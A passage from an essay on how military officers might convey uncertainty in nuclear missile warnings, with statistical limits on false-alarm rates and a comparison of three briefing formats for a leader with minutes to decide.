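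Asking another machine doesn't solve this either. The Cipher Brief, a national security website, suggests that analysts ask a chatbot how likely an event is and compare its answer with their own. In its example, ChatGPT gave a 30–50% chance of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine. The comparison is useful only for events that happen often enough for analysts to check how accurate the chatbot's estimates are.

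Engineers can still put a limit on the false-alarm rate. If the chance of a false alarm is p per trial and the trials are independent, the chance of none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest false-alarm rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

A system that raises no false alarms in ten years of daily trials (about 3,650 trials) could still have about a 1-in-1,200 chance of a false alarm each day, or roughly one false alarm every three years.

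Counting more trials does not necessarily help. Space Force staff handle about 6,500 possible missile events a month, or 780,000 in ten years. If they handled all of them without error, the upper limit on the error rate would be one in 260,000 per event. With more than 200 events a day, that is still about one in 1,200 per day.

If the system detects 99% of attacks and its false-alarm rate is at that limit, a peacetime alarm means only about a 1% chance of attack. The true false-alarm rate may be much lower, which would make an attack more likely when the alarm sounds, but we can't tell from the record. A clean record would have to last about 8,300 years to justify 91% certainty in peacetime on its own. With the invented crisis base rate, it would have to cover about 83 years of crisis days.

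Even these figures are generous. They depend on a detection rate that nobody has tested on a real attack. Days are also not fully independent, since the sun lines up with a satellite and a missile field only at certain times. After a major software update, earlier clean days are weaker evidence about the new version.

Kent reserved "possible" for events that analysts had to report but could not put odds on. A nuclear attack arguably belongs in that group. But a leader with minutes to decide will form some estimate anyway, so a rough range with its assumptions stated is more useful than no number.

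### One warning, three ways

In the false attack used earlier to compare two warning screens, one satellite reports 20 launches and a second detects none. The software shows 94%, but with the invented crisis base rate, the chance of a real attack is only about 1.5%, or even lower if the software has not counted the second satellite.

| Briefing | What the officer tells the leader | What the leader can do in two minutes |
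|---|---|---|
| **Bare verdict** | "North America is under missile attack. High confidence." | Accept it, reject it, or use the time to ask why |
| **Single percentage** | "There is a 94% chance that North America is under missile attack." | Compare it with the certainty needed for a launch |
| **Evidence and known faults** | "One satellite has reported 20 missiles from a single field. A second satellite watching that field has detected none. Sunlight and faulty data have caused reports like this before. The computer shows 94%, but it treats attacks as far more common than they are. We put the chance below 2 in 100, from thin evidence. Radar should detect any real missiles within seven minutes. We are calling the first satellite's ground station now." | Wait for the radar, order precautions, and ask what the ground station found |

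The percentage may be the most dangerous of these. It seems to be exactly the number that the threshold rule requires, so a leader whose rule is to launch at 91% would launch. The bare verdict is just as wrong, but it is so vague that a careful leader might ask what it is based on.

The longer briefing is 73 words and takes about 30 seconds to say, so it fits the time officers seem to have. It also follows the directive's advice to explain the causes of uncertainty and name what would change the judgment, because it tells the leader that the two satellites disagree and when better evidence will arrive.

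This format has weaknesses too. It requires the crew to have already noticed the conflict between the satellites and to know how the software was trained. The "2 in 100" depends on the base rate, and if the risk of attack that day were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the chance could be as high as 14 in 100. A list of past faults could also cause a leader to dismiss a real attack, so officers should mention only faults that fit the data and say which ones they have ruled out. If both satellites and the radars had detected missiles, the same format would make the warning more convincing.

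No published experiment seems to have compared briefings like these. Researchers could do so fairly easily with simulated alarms and a two-minute limit, as long as some alarms represented real attacks and others were false.

### Can a leader hear too much doubt?

The main objection to a briefing like this is that doubt may paralyze a leader. As with disbelief, paralysis matters less for a launch than for urgent precautions such as getting bombers into the air. An officer can reduce the problem by separating the decisions, for example by saying the evidence is too weak to justify a launch but strong enough to justify moving the president to safety.

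Some evidence suggests that too much hedging makes advice less useful. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) varied how much uncertainty a language model expressed, and people trusted it most and performed best when it expressed a moderate amount. Their tasks were very different from a nuclear crisis, and expressing a fixed amount of doubt would be wrong for missile warnings because some deserve much more doubt than others.

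A leader may also ignore the stated uncertainty. Kent admitted that many readers would miss a careful writer's exact meaning. Participants in Pogrebna and Paul's workshop noticed that confident speakers often shaped decisions more than the data did. If a general sounds certain while reading out a 2% chance, the president may remember the general's tone instead of the number.

Crews may have their own reasons to understate or exaggerate doubt. The official demand for "unambiguous" warning could make an officer reluctant to admit that data from two satellites conflict. An officer afraid of blame might instead hedge every report, and the president would soon learn to ignore the hedges.

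A specific doubt is harder to overlook than a general one. A president who hears that "radar should detect any real missiles within seven minutes" has a reason to wait and knows when to ask again, while "we have moderate confidence" gives no guidance on what to do.
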